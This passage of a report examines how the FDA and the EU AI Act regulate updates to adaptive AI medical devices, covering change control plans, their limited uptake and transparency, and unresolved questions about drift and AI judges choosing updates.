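| *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* | 870 radiology AI devices listed up to April 2026 | 34 (3.9%) |

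The share in the last row is low partly because FDA authorised many devices before plans existed. But the counts also conflict. The radiology review found 22 devices with plans from 2025 alone. Added to the 28 from 2024 in the second row, that makes 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found for three years. Inconsistent public records may explain some of the difference. For 9 of the radiology review's 34 devices, FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the researchers had to resolve the mismatch by hand.

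Most of the planned changes in the radiology review involved retraining on new data, supporting more equipment, or improving the algorithm. A company can easily describe and test such changes in advance.

Public information about the plans is uneven. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the 43 plans had a public list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Parts missing from the public record may still be in the confidential file that FDA reviewed. The radiology review scored the devices' public documentation from 0 to 8, and the scores covered the whole range, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or stated how much decline would trigger retraining, so a hospital can't tell from them when the manufacturer would act.

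Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity and attribute it to still-unidentified barriers. They found the process generally accessible to manufacturers with different levels of experience, so inexperience does not seem to be one of those barriers.

### The EU AI Act

The United States leaves such rules to the agency for each sector, while the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems in general, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains. Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation.

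Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

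This is close to FDA's approach, but providers have much less guidance on how to use it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. It adds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the Medical Devices Regulation, so a manufacturer has to judge the same update by two different tests. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no EU instrument yet provides a procedure equivalent to FDA's plan. However, Article 43(4) is binding law, unlike FDA's detailed recommendations.

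Article 12 of the Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. Such logs could show when a device began to behave differently, but not necessarily why the provider changed it. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which some of the evidence on code review suggests is a danger. Both articles concern the system in use, and neither requires a person to approve each update. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

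These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2027 as the start date for AI in products such as medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

### What advance approval does well

Advance approval makes good use of reviewers' time because FDA can examine one plan carefully, and the manufacturer can then release several updates without waiting for FDA each time. Patients get improvements sooner, and manufacturers have less reason to leave known faults unfixed.

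The plan also commits the manufacturer to a test before anyone knows the result. Agentic Harness Engineering similarly attaches predictions to its edits, but under a plan, a manufacturer whose change fails the test may not release it and can't choose an easier measure afterwards. FDA can judge whether the data, tests and pass marks are good enough without understanding the model's weights, and people can do this for a retrained model as well as for an edited text file.

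### Changes that nobody can describe beforehand

The main limit is that a plan can cover only changes that somebody can describe and test in advance. FDA believes that most changes to a device's indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, would be too difficult to assess before they happen. One example is the patient monitor that learned to predict instability, which FDA would return to ordinary review. This works when the manufacturer notices the new ability. An agent that decides for itself what to change would often make changes that no plan had described.

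Performance can also decline because hospitals or patients change while the device stays the same. US reporting of adverse events is bad at detecting this because a gradual decline does not count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness.

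Even for changes that fit a plan, regulators leave the hardest decisions to the manufacturer. According to Afdideh and colleagues, neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version, what performance is acceptable, how to detect drift, or what records would stand up to scrutiny.

Afdideh and colleagues' own system, AEGIS, shows what a more exact set of rules could look like. In a test on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the first model had a sensitivity of 0.723. AEGIS sent a later version for clinical review because its score of 0.702, though above the absolute minimum, was too far below the first model's. It then approved the next version, even though it scored lower, at 0.697, and someone would have to study the full decision rules to see why. Afdideh and colleagues describe the thresholds as illustrative.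 AEGIS also detects only changes in a device's input data, so it would miss a change in what the same symptoms mean.

Generative AI makes the tests even harder to specify. A manufacturer might use one language model to judge another's answers and choose the update that scores best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA considers how to keep AI judges independent and asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but does not specify what evidence would support a change that a judge had selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of every such change, and accepts that the feasibility and benefits of its proposals still need testing.
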